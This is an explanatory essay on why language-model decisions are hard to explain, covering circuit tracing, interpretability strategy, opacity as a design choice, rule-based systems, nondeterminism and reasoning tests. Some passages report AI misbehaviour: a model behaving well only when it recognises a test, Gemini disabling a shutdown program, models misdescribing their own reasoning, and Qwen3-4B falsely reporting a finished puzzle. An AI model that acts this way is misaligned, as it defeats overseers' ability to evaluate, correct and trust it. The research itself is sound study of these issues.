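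The researchers tested the two paths separately. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, but the model's answer changed to 98, whose last digit is what adding 9 to 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The separation of the paths is better supported, because suppressing the size features also didn't affect the last-digit path.

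The feature for 6 and 9 has the same role outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. A label that fit one sum only by chance probably would not have predicted this.

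The researchers also asked the model how it had reached 95. It described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the graph for its answer contained the same kinds of features as before, with separate paths for the size and the last digit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why the description was wrong. The model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but it learned to add through adjustments to its weights, which did not have to follow any human method.

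The model's description is a good justification, since carrying the 1 does prove that the answer is 95, but it is false as an account of what caused the answer. A customer who asked the lender's model for its reasons could likewise get a reply that justifies the decision but misstates its cause.

Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features even in arithmetic when they relied on samples of ordinary text. They first took the feature for 6 plus 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5, and discovered the mistake by looking at the complete set of sums. No complete set exists for loan applications or medical histories, and the researchers expect labels to be less reliable in such areas.

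### What circuit tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model computed.

The work is also slow. A trained researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanisms in ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, but testing it can take longer. Anthropic says a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. Each graph explains a single token. If the lender's model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before "refuse", tracing all of them at an hour each would take one person about six months. Most of those tokens would not need tracing, but someone would first have to find out which ones did.

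The method misses some things that would matter a great deal to the applicant. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues write that this gap makes some of their graphs "essentially useless". For example, they traced a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. In their graph, the answer "B" came mainly from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", and the graph did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

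Researchers also cannot interpret the corrections or trace where they came from. In one test, a user asked for malicious software, scrambling the words and capitalizing letters at random, and the model refused. Almost every node for the scrambled words was a correction, so the researchers could not tell what had led to the refusal. The features had learned to imitate the model mostly on ordinary text, and they imitated it badly on this prompt. The graphs are therefore open to the same objection that Hendrycks and Hiscott make to short summaries, which is that they fail in the unusual cases where risks often arise.

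An output can also depend on features that stay inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline a question by default, and familiar names suppress them. When the model invents facts about someone whose name it recognises, it does so partly because these features stayed inactive. An ordinary attribution graph contains only active features, so researchers can include an inactive one only if they already suspect that it matters.

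Features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with the word "during", but found no feature that was active in all twelve. An investigator who suppressed a single "postcode" feature might leave several other postcode features in place.

Finally, the replacement model can add steps that the original lacks or hide some that it has. One of its features can affect many later layers at once, so a computation that the original repeats over several layers may appear as a single step. This makes the graph easier to read, but it may misrepresent the original's computation. To measure this, the researchers made the same changes in the adapted replacement and in the original. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences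 grew considerably over further layers. Predictions about how strongly one feature influences another were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.72 between the predicted and measured effects. The graphs are thus a good source of hypotheses, but each important claim needs to be tested in its own experiment.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the complexity of the mechanisms was their most consistent finding. They think that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe them faithfully. This gives considerable support to the view that no short and accurate account of a model exists. But a partial account of one output can still predict the effect of a particular change, as it did for preeclampsia and for the journal's date, which is often what a person asking about a decision needs.

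A partial account is much weaker evidence that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss computation that matters for safety, so finding no problem is only modest evidence that a model is safe. Likewise, a lender that found no feature for ethnicity in its graphs could not rule out that ethnicity had played a part.

### Full understanding or narrower aims

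Researchers disagree about what to do with such incomplete methods. In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they found it hard to tell whether they were making progress. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, an earlier tool for finding features. They made the features match the model's activity more closely, but could not say what the improvement would let anyone do. They then tested a practical prediction, that a detector built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, and found it mostly false.

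The team now ties its projects to proxy tasks, measurable problems on current models that stand in for a longer-term goal. In one such task, researchers secretly train a goal into a model and their colleagues try to discover it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the announcement, Nanda likewise recommends work that researchers can test on today's models. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work this way.

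The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of harmful behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate of harmful behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to understand the rest of the network, and sparse features worked no better than the simple subtraction.

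Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior by reading its chain of thought and changing its instructions, without looking inside the model. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a program that was about to shut it down before it had finished its tasks. The team read the model's chain of thought and guessed that its instructions conflicted. When they rewrote the instructions so that shutdown clearly took priority, the model complied every time.

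Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself and not for his team. He compares testing a model from outside to finding a software error by printing out a few values at a time. Each test yields little information and may mislead. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the running program, can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who do not know why a safety measure works cannot tell when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may differ greatly from current ones.

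Gao argues that researchers can measure the progress of ambitious research. They can replace part of a model's activity with the values their explanation predicts and check whether the model still performs as well. He also points to simpler explanations. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team used new models trained to have sparse weights, so little can yet be inferred from the comparison about models that people already use. Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, and that full understanding "might not even be possible".

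One reader of Gao's essay replied that answering even a single question about a model might require understanding all of it. To be certain of the answer, a researcher has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would change it. This is harder in practice because when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate. The reader also asked how Gao's goal differs from the pragmatic one if he would accept answers that are reliable but not certain. This is a good objection to the word "full", but it does little to weaken Gao's case for deeper understanding.

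Another reader defended Gao by pointing to a limit of the pragmatic approach. If developers build a detector for deception and then train the model until the detector stops flagging it, the training may have removed the deception or only moved it to activity that the detector misses. Researchers who understood the cause of the deception could correct it directly and would depend less on the detector.

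Proxy tasks have a related weakness. *balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision* supports the change of direction but warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the further it may drift from the real goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept this danger. Their example is a lie detector that catches a model only if it writes that it should lie. Such a detector would pass an easy test but fail against real deception. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* goes further and argues that pursuing a score displaces understanding altogether. It also criticises NLAs, newer tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. Nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given description, and the description may be invented.

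*AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, presents networks with fewer than 1,500 weights that nobody has yet interpreted. Llama 3.1 405B has at least 270 million times as many weights. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, but if networks this small remain uninterpreted, the ambitious goal of explaining a whole commercial model is probably still far off.

For the refused applicant, the narrower programme might be enough. Suppose she suspects that the model inferred her ethnicity from her postcode. Changing the postcode on the form shows that the postcode mattered, but the model might have used it to estimate something else, such as local house prices. An investigator with the weights could look for activity that corresponds to ethnicity, suppress it, and see whether the probability of "refuse" falls from 0.62. If it did, and tests had confirmed the label for that activity, she would have good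 evidence of discrimination. If the probability stayed the same, the lender might still have discriminated, because the information might reach the output by a route the investigator had not found. Ruling out every such route would require something close to the full understanding Gao wants.

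## The view that opacity is a choice made by developers and deployers

An investigator who wants to test the lender's model for discrimination needs the model's weights and a record of the application. She often has neither, because the developer keeps the weights private and the lender never saved the record. Better interpretability research would not help her without them. Some legal scholars attribute all of the opacity to decisions by developers and deployers, the organisations that put a model to use.

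### From coffee makers to language models

*Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024) starts from abstraction, a basic technique of computer science without which large programs would be almost impossible to build. It means describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how they are related. A component that squares numbers might multiply 7 by 7 or add up seven sevens, and other programmers can use it without knowing which.

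Their example is a coffee maker. If it has a built-in grinder, the manufacturer is to blame for badly ground coffee, but if it takes ready-ground coffee, the user is responsible for the grind. When designers choose what goes inside the machine, they therefore also decide who is responsible, although they usually make that choice for efficiency or profit. Designers often don't document the choice, and once people are used to the product, they forget that it could have been designed differently.

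The same thing can happen with medical software. Selbst and colleagues imagine a developer that trains a tumour detector on evenly lit images but lets it accept any image. A doctor submits one taken with a bright light in the room, the software misses the cancer and the patient dies. The doctor didn't know that lighting mattered. One sentence in the instructions would have been enough to warn her, so her ignorance had nothing to do with the complexity of the network.

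In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) extends this reasoning to the transformer, the layered, attention-based design used in large language models. He argues that its opacity results from abstraction choices, which are design decisions that trade interpretability or control for performance or convenience. Developers let training find whatever patterns give the most accurate output, and often reject decision trees, rule-based systems and small neural networks as less accurate or harder to scale. He says the same of AI agents that act without supervision, because a developer who specifies only a reward has given up control over how the agent will earn it. In his view, courts should therefore not let developers use opacity as an excuse.

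The comparison with the coffee maker is limited because the manufacturer's engineers can open the machine and explain the grinder, whereas even the developer of a language model cannot read its weights. Abungu considers a similar objection, that abstraction may hide features but does not create opacity. He replies that building such networks continues abstraction into extreme complexity, and that failing to choose more thoughtfully is also a choice.

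Abungu's argument supports holding developers responsible for choosing an opaque kind of model, but it does not refute the view that no short explanation of the model exists. A developer can choose a kind of model that is inherently opaque, just as a builder who uses glass for a wall beside a football pitch has chosen a fragile wall, even though glass is inherently fragile.

Abungu also answers two objections made on the industry's behalf. The first is that developers fund interpretability research, which he regards as an attempt to repair a problem they created by putting performance first. The second is that nearly all developers use the same methods. He replies, correctly, that courts have held that a whole industry's custom can fall short of reasonable care. Still, if every developer uses transformers, one likely reason is that no model that is easier to interpret performs as well.

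### Complexity as a cover for secrecy

In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone distinguishes opacity caused by complexity, lack of expertise and secrecy, much as Burrell did. He argues that organisations sometimes use complexity as an excuse to avoid answering for decisions that benefit them.

His main example is nH Predict, a tool that the American health insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after an illness or injury. Journalists found that managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after the tool came into use. According to a lawsuit, patients won about nine in ten of their appeals, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. That success rate is a strong reason to check the refusals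 that were not appealed, though it does not show that 90% of all refusals were wrong, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

UnitedHealth could have counted refusals and successful appeals without looking inside the tool. It resisted disclosure for years, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to hand over policies, training materials and other internal documents. The court did not require it to publish any source code.

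Cofone does not describe nH Predict as a language model, and he grants that the complexity of language models is a "real limitation". His closing statement that opacity is not a fact about technology is therefore too strong. His narrower claim, that a system can be hard to explain fully and still open to scrutiny, holds for language models too. The lender could publish its error rates and its refusal rates for different groups even if no one understands the weights.

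Organisations also defend secrecy by saying that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. Cofone answers that people can game a system only if they can easily change the criteria it uses without becoming better candidates. Someone who pays her bills on time for years to improve her credit score has also become a safer borrower. The defence is stronger for a language model that reads free text. If applicants learned that a certain phrase in a covering letter made approval more likely, they could all easily add it. That risk would justify keeping the phrase secret, but it would not justify withholding the error rates.

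### The choices behind one refusal

In the loan example, the developer decides whether to publish the training data. If it does not, outsiders cannot check whether the data included, for example, lending records from a time when banks avoided certain neighbourhoods. Publication would reveal possible sources of bias but not why one application failed, because training combined trillions of tokens into the same weights. The guidelines for annotators are easier to use, since they are short enough to read and state what the developer wanted.

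The lender decides what to record. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, includes the lender's own instructions as well as the application. Suppose an employee included the plain English instruction "be careful with applicants from the harbour district". That line might explain more about the refusal than any study of the weights. If the lender saves only the word "refused", nobody can find the instruction, rerun the application or learn that the random draw was 0.50. Full records contain personal data, which gives the lender good reason to restrict access and delete them eventually, but does not justify failing to record the temperature.

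The supplier decides whether to announce updates and keep old versions available. Suppose it replaces the model in February without telling anyone, and in March the applicant complains about a refusal in January. The lender reruns her form and gets a probability of 0.41 for "refuse" instead of 0.62. The lender can't learn anything about the January decision from the new figure, because a different model produced it. If the supplier has deleted the old weights, nobody could explain the refusal even after a breakthrough in interpretability. A lender could insist on a fixed version in its contract.

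A developer may hide the chain of thought or show only a summary, for example to stop competitors from training models on the full text. The lender may discard whatever it receives. Either way, the applicant loses text that the model processed before it produced "refuse". That text may not faithfully describe what caused the decision, but it can still expose a simple mistake, such as reading a monthly income as a yearly one.

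Deployers do not always make these choices knowingly. Mulligan and Bamberger, in *Procurement as Policy*, point out that public agencies buy machine-learning systems through ordinary procurement, so they and the public have little influence on the design and may know little about it. An agency that signs a supplier's standard contract may have accepted missing logs and unannounced updates without discussing either. Cofone advises buyers to ask before purchase what a system optimises for and how its errors are distributed. If the supplier refuses to say, buyers should ask what harm that particular disclosure would do.

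The lender also chose to use a language model. A rule-based system could have applied the lender's missed-payment policy without exception, and any employee could have read the rule.

### When a readable model is good enough

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. An interpretable model has a restricted form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules, which an algorithm can still learn from data.

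Rudin rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. She reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data, which means tables with interpretable columns such as age or number of missed payments. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate.

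Clerical mistakes are also less likely with the simpler model. If staff enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, a form with 130 items has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), compared with about 2% for a form with two items.

Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved accuracy much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

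Rudin objects that explanations added afterwards may match a model's outputs without describing how it produced them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS scores and used race as a factor, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. She replies that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. ProPublica's model could match many of the scores and still be wrong about how COMPAS calculated them.

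Rudin thinks companies prefer opaque models partly because they can charge for each prediction, and she sees no clear way to profit from a model that consists of three published rules. Her argument supports the view that opacity is often a commercial choice.

Her evidence covers a limited range of tasks, however, and does not show that a short list of rules would be enough to interpret a letter. She writes that in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. For images, she accepts that deep networks are much more accurate and claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

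The main objection to treating opacity as a choice is that no readable model matches a large language model's general ability to summarise a complaint, answer questions about it and draft a reply in another language. Abungu's own alternatives would fall far short. An institution that wants to avoid using an opaque model for such work would have to use human staff.

Many decisions need only a small part of that ability. The lender could use a language model to find the date of a missed payment in a long letter, have an employee check the date, and let an ordinary program apply the policy. The model would still be opaque, but anyone could compare its answer with the letter.

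### Training a transformer to be readable

Gao's case for ambitious interpretability relied partly on models with sparse weights, which are an attempt to make the transformer itself more readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each block and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

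They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task well after they replaced the activity of everything else with its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

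The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention step then copies the type to the end of the text, where the model uses it.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake. Very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts a failure nobody has yet observed is much more useful than one that only fits past outputs.

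Among models of the same size, those with more weights set to zero were easier to interpret but predicted code less well. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of comparable ability, partly because current chips handle scattered zeros inefficiently. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Llama 3.1 405B has thousands of times as many. They think sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", and that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

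They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one and learned how to translate internal activity between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark, a result they call preliminary. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be interpreted one by one, far more than in an ordinary model. Developers can therefore choose a more readable transformer for small models and simple tasks, but nobody has shown that they can do so for a model with the abilities that customers now expect.

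### What full disclosure would leave unexplained

Suppose the developer published the weights, the training data and the annotators' guidelines, and the lender handed over its prompt, settings, random seed and chain of thought. The applicant's expert could reproduce the refusal and measure how much the postcode mattered. She could read the instruction about the harbour district, look for changes that would have led to approval, and test whether the model treated similar applicants from different groups differently. Only choices by the two companies had prevented her from doing this.

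She would still lack a short account of how the model got from the postcode to "refuse". Circuit tracing might give her part of one, but the developer could not disclose the rest because it doesn't have it either. In this case the lender could have avoided that problem too, by using a rule-based system. If a decision depended on understanding a long and unusual letter, no readable program could replace the model. A model able to understand the letter would remain partly opaque, unless researchers find a much more efficient way to build readable networks.

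## How probabilistic generation differs from explicit logical reasoning

A rule-based system needs only three written rules to decide the loan application:

1. A payment counts as missed if it arrives more than 30 days after it was due.
2. An applicant has a recent missed payment if a payment she missed was due in the 12 months before she applied.
3. The lender refuses every applicant with a recent missed payment and approves everyone else.

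Suppose the applicant applied on 10 September, and her payment due on 3 March arrived on 20 April. The program can print how it reached its decision:

- The payment was due on 3 March and arrived on 20 April, so it was 48 days late.
- 48 is more than 30, so she missed the payment (rule 1).
- 3 March falls in the 12 months before 10 September, so she has a recent missed payment (rule 2).
- The lender refuses the application (rule 3).

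A list like this, in which every step follows by a rule from the facts or from earlier steps, is a derivation. The program reached "refuse" by carrying out these steps, so the derivation is both the cause of the result and its explanation. It shows the applicant the mechanism and the factors that mattered. She can also work out what would have changed the result. If the payment had arrived on 2 April, it would have been exactly 30 days late and the lender would have approved her. The derivation also justifies the refusal under the lender's policy. With the language model, the lender needed a separate investigation for each of these answers, and the justification did not match the cause.

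The rules also settle what did not matter. None of them mentions the postcode, so the postcode cannot have affected the decision. Researchers who trace a language model's circuits and find no sign of the postcode cannot be nearly as sure. (Late payments may still be more common in poor neighbourhoods, so the rules could put a group at a disadvantage without mentioning it.)

### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

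Programmers had built this kind of explanation into software by the 1970s. MYCIN was a rule-based program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could question it.

In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply. It had already established that the bacterium was rod-shaped, gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was strong evidence that the bacterium belonged to the enterobacteria, the family that includes *E. coli*. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN printed the next goal, identifying the species, and the rule that led to it.

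The doctor could type HOW to trace MYCIN's reasoning backwards. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established the bacterium's use of oxygen, the program identified the rule that supplied the answer. When the doctor asked about the stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN could do this because it recorded every goal it pursued, every rule it tried and, when a rule failed, the condition that caused the failure. The programmers had also built the rules from 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so the rule the doctor read was a translation of the rule the program had run.

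MYCIN's rules were explicit but not strictly deductive. Each conclusion had a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the evidence supported it. In one case the certainty that an organism was *E. coli* started at the doctor's own estimate of 0.3, and three rules raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and then 0.74. These numbers were not probabilities, since the same organism also scored 0.7 for a different identity and the two add up to more than 1. Uncertainty does not by itself make a program opaque, because a doctor could still see which rules had contributed to each of MYCIN's conclusions.

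Clancey found a limit to these explanations when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug collects in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth, but the rule did not include this reason, so MYCIN could not give it. MYCIN also could not explain why it asked one question before another, and often the only reason was the order in which someone had entered the rules. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians often could not do so either.

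A derivation shows that a decision follows from the rules, but somebody still has to justify the rules themselves. If the applicant asks why the limit is 30 days and not 60, the lender's managers have to answer.

### Validity and likelihood

The steps in the loan derivation are valid, which means that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. If rule 1 holds and the payment was 48 days late, then she must have missed the payment. Validity does not guarantee that the premises are true. If the payment arrived on 20 March but a clerk typed "20 April", every step is still valid but the refusal is wrong.

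A language model computes how probable a continuation is, given the text so far. Suppose the text is "The lender refuses everyone who missed a payment. This applicant missed a payment. The lender therefore". A model will probably give "refuses" a high probability, because people who write two such sentences usually go on to write the conclusion that follows from them. Here the likely continuation is also the valid one, but this is not always so. A false belief can be so common that it is the most likely continuation, and a correct conclusion can be so surprising that few people would write it.

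Language models may still be able to reason despite this difference. The transistors in a pocket calculator only follow the laws of physics, yet the calculator does correct arithmetic. Similarly, training could produce weights that give nearly all the probability to valid conclusions, and only experiments can show how far it has done so.

### Different answers at temperature zero

The three-rule program gives the same answer every time it receives the same application. A language model's answers vary because of sampling, but an operator can switch sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, which by convention makes the software always choose the highest-scoring token. Even then, identical applications often get different answers on real servers.

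Rounding is part of the cause. Computers store a model's numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model's scores are sums of thousands of products, so adding the products in a different order can likewise change the scores slightly.

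Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order would differ between two runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) rejects a common theory that it differs because the many processors on a chip work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. The AI company's engineers repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same result each time.

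They traced the variation to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. To save time, the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. An applicant's result can therefore depend on how many unrelated requests the server is handling at that moment.

To measure the effect, the engineers gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's place of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, but this small difference led to others over the rest of the 1,000 tokens.

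The engineers then made the order of addition independent of the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test on a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds, or by about 62%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar method. The software it describes also lets users set a seed for each request, so that they can repeat an answer even when the software samples. A supplier that runs an open-weight model can therefore offer repeatable answers if it accepts slower or more expensive service.

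Rounding would not change the decision on an application for which "refuse" scores 2.0 and "approve" scores 1.5, because the gap is too large. It could reverse the decision if the two scores were almost equal. It could also change one word early in a long chain of thought and so change the final decision.

Repeatable answers make a refusal easier to investigate, but they do not explain it by themselves. After the fix, the model generated the same text about Feynman 1,000 times, and the engineers knew no more than before about why it produced those words.

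### Changing the names, the numbers and the kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal. They suggest that language models instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. This is more precise than the common criticism that models only match patterns and do not reason, since applying a rule also requires recognising a pattern.

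The concept of validity suggests a way to test whether a system follows the logic of a problem. A valid argument remains valid if someone consistently replaces the names in it or adds a true but irrelevant premise, so neither change should affect such a system. New numbers change the answer but not the method, so they should have little effect on the accuracy of a system that has learned the method.

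Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, possibly because some of the originals had ended up in the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time.

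The scores also varied from one set of versions to another, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but it is weak evidence. If a model had an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions would typically differ by about 18 points by chance alone.

Their test with irrelevant information is more convincing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Irrelevant remarks like this lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by more than 65% in the worst case. Several models did no better after seeing eight worked versions of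 the same question without the irrelevant remark.

In school problems, a number that follows "but" usually matters, and the models seem to have relied on that pattern. The result is good evidence that they were not following the logic of these problems. However, most of the models were small, and all date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the drops indicates little about current models.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

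In June 2025 another group at Apple, with several of the same members, started a larger dispute with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested models that write a long chain of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 need 255.

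The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure, so that they only had to follow it, did not help. Difficulty depended on more than the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move puzzle about getting three pairs of people across a river. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

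Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that the model Claude Opus largely wrote, makes several objections:

- Some of the river puzzles were impossible. With six or more pairs and a boat for three people, no solution exists, yet the test counted these cases as failures.
- Long solutions can exceed the limit on a model's output. At 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a solution for 12 or perhaps 13 disks. Some models also stopped early and wrote that they wanted to avoid making the answer too long.
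- When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they were highly accurate. Lawsen calls this test preliminary, because it included few trials.

The first objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues restricted the river puzzles to fewer than six pairs in a revised version. They also removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the output limit can't explain the failures at 8 disks, where a full solution takes only about 2,550 tokens and the models typically made their first illegal move after about 40 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models on the same puzzle, also found that the models never reached their output limit.

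Random sampling does not explain the failures either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles with sampling and collapsed at 9 disks, but it collapsed at 8 disks when the temperature was set to zero, which removes the sampling.

Lawsen's program test shows that the models could state a correct procedure. It does not show that they worked it out, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and they had probably seen many solutions. Equally, a failure to list every move does not show that a model lacks the procedure. Lawsen points out that small errors accumulate over a long solution. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others and without correcting mistakes, the chance of getting all *T* steps right is

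$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^T.$$

A model that makes 99% of its moves correctly would solve the 8-disk puzzle only about 8% of the time, and one that makes 99.9% correctly would solve it about 77% of the time. A small, steady error rate can therefore look like a collapse. But a steady error rate does not explain all the results, since the river puzzle needs only 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed earlier in the 12-disk puzzle than in the 10-disk one. The experiments support only the conclusion that these models could not reliably carry out a procedure that a simple program carries out perfectly.

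*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. The small model Qwen3-4B had to move 7 disks, which takes 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves, then put disk 5 on the smaller disk 3. It continued with invalid moves and stopped at move 63, falsely stating that all the disks had arrived. A rule-based program would have rejected move 23 because it checks every move against the rules, whereas the language model only had to produce a plausible next line.

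Training models on puzzles helps them solve some kinds but not others. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, trained several models on four kinds of puzzle. The best result for rearranging stacks of blocks was 97% on puzzles like those in training and 81% on puzzles outside that range, but every model scored zero on river crossings. The experiments used models such as T5, which is much older than today's assistants, so they are better evidence about learning from examples than about what current models can do.

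### Evidence against mere copying

Circuit tracing adds evidence about what happens inside models, beyond what they write. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. They found that features for Dallas being in Texas led to separate features for Austin being the capital of Texas, which suggests that Claude combined two facts rather than recalling a memorised answer. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the answer changed to Sacramento.

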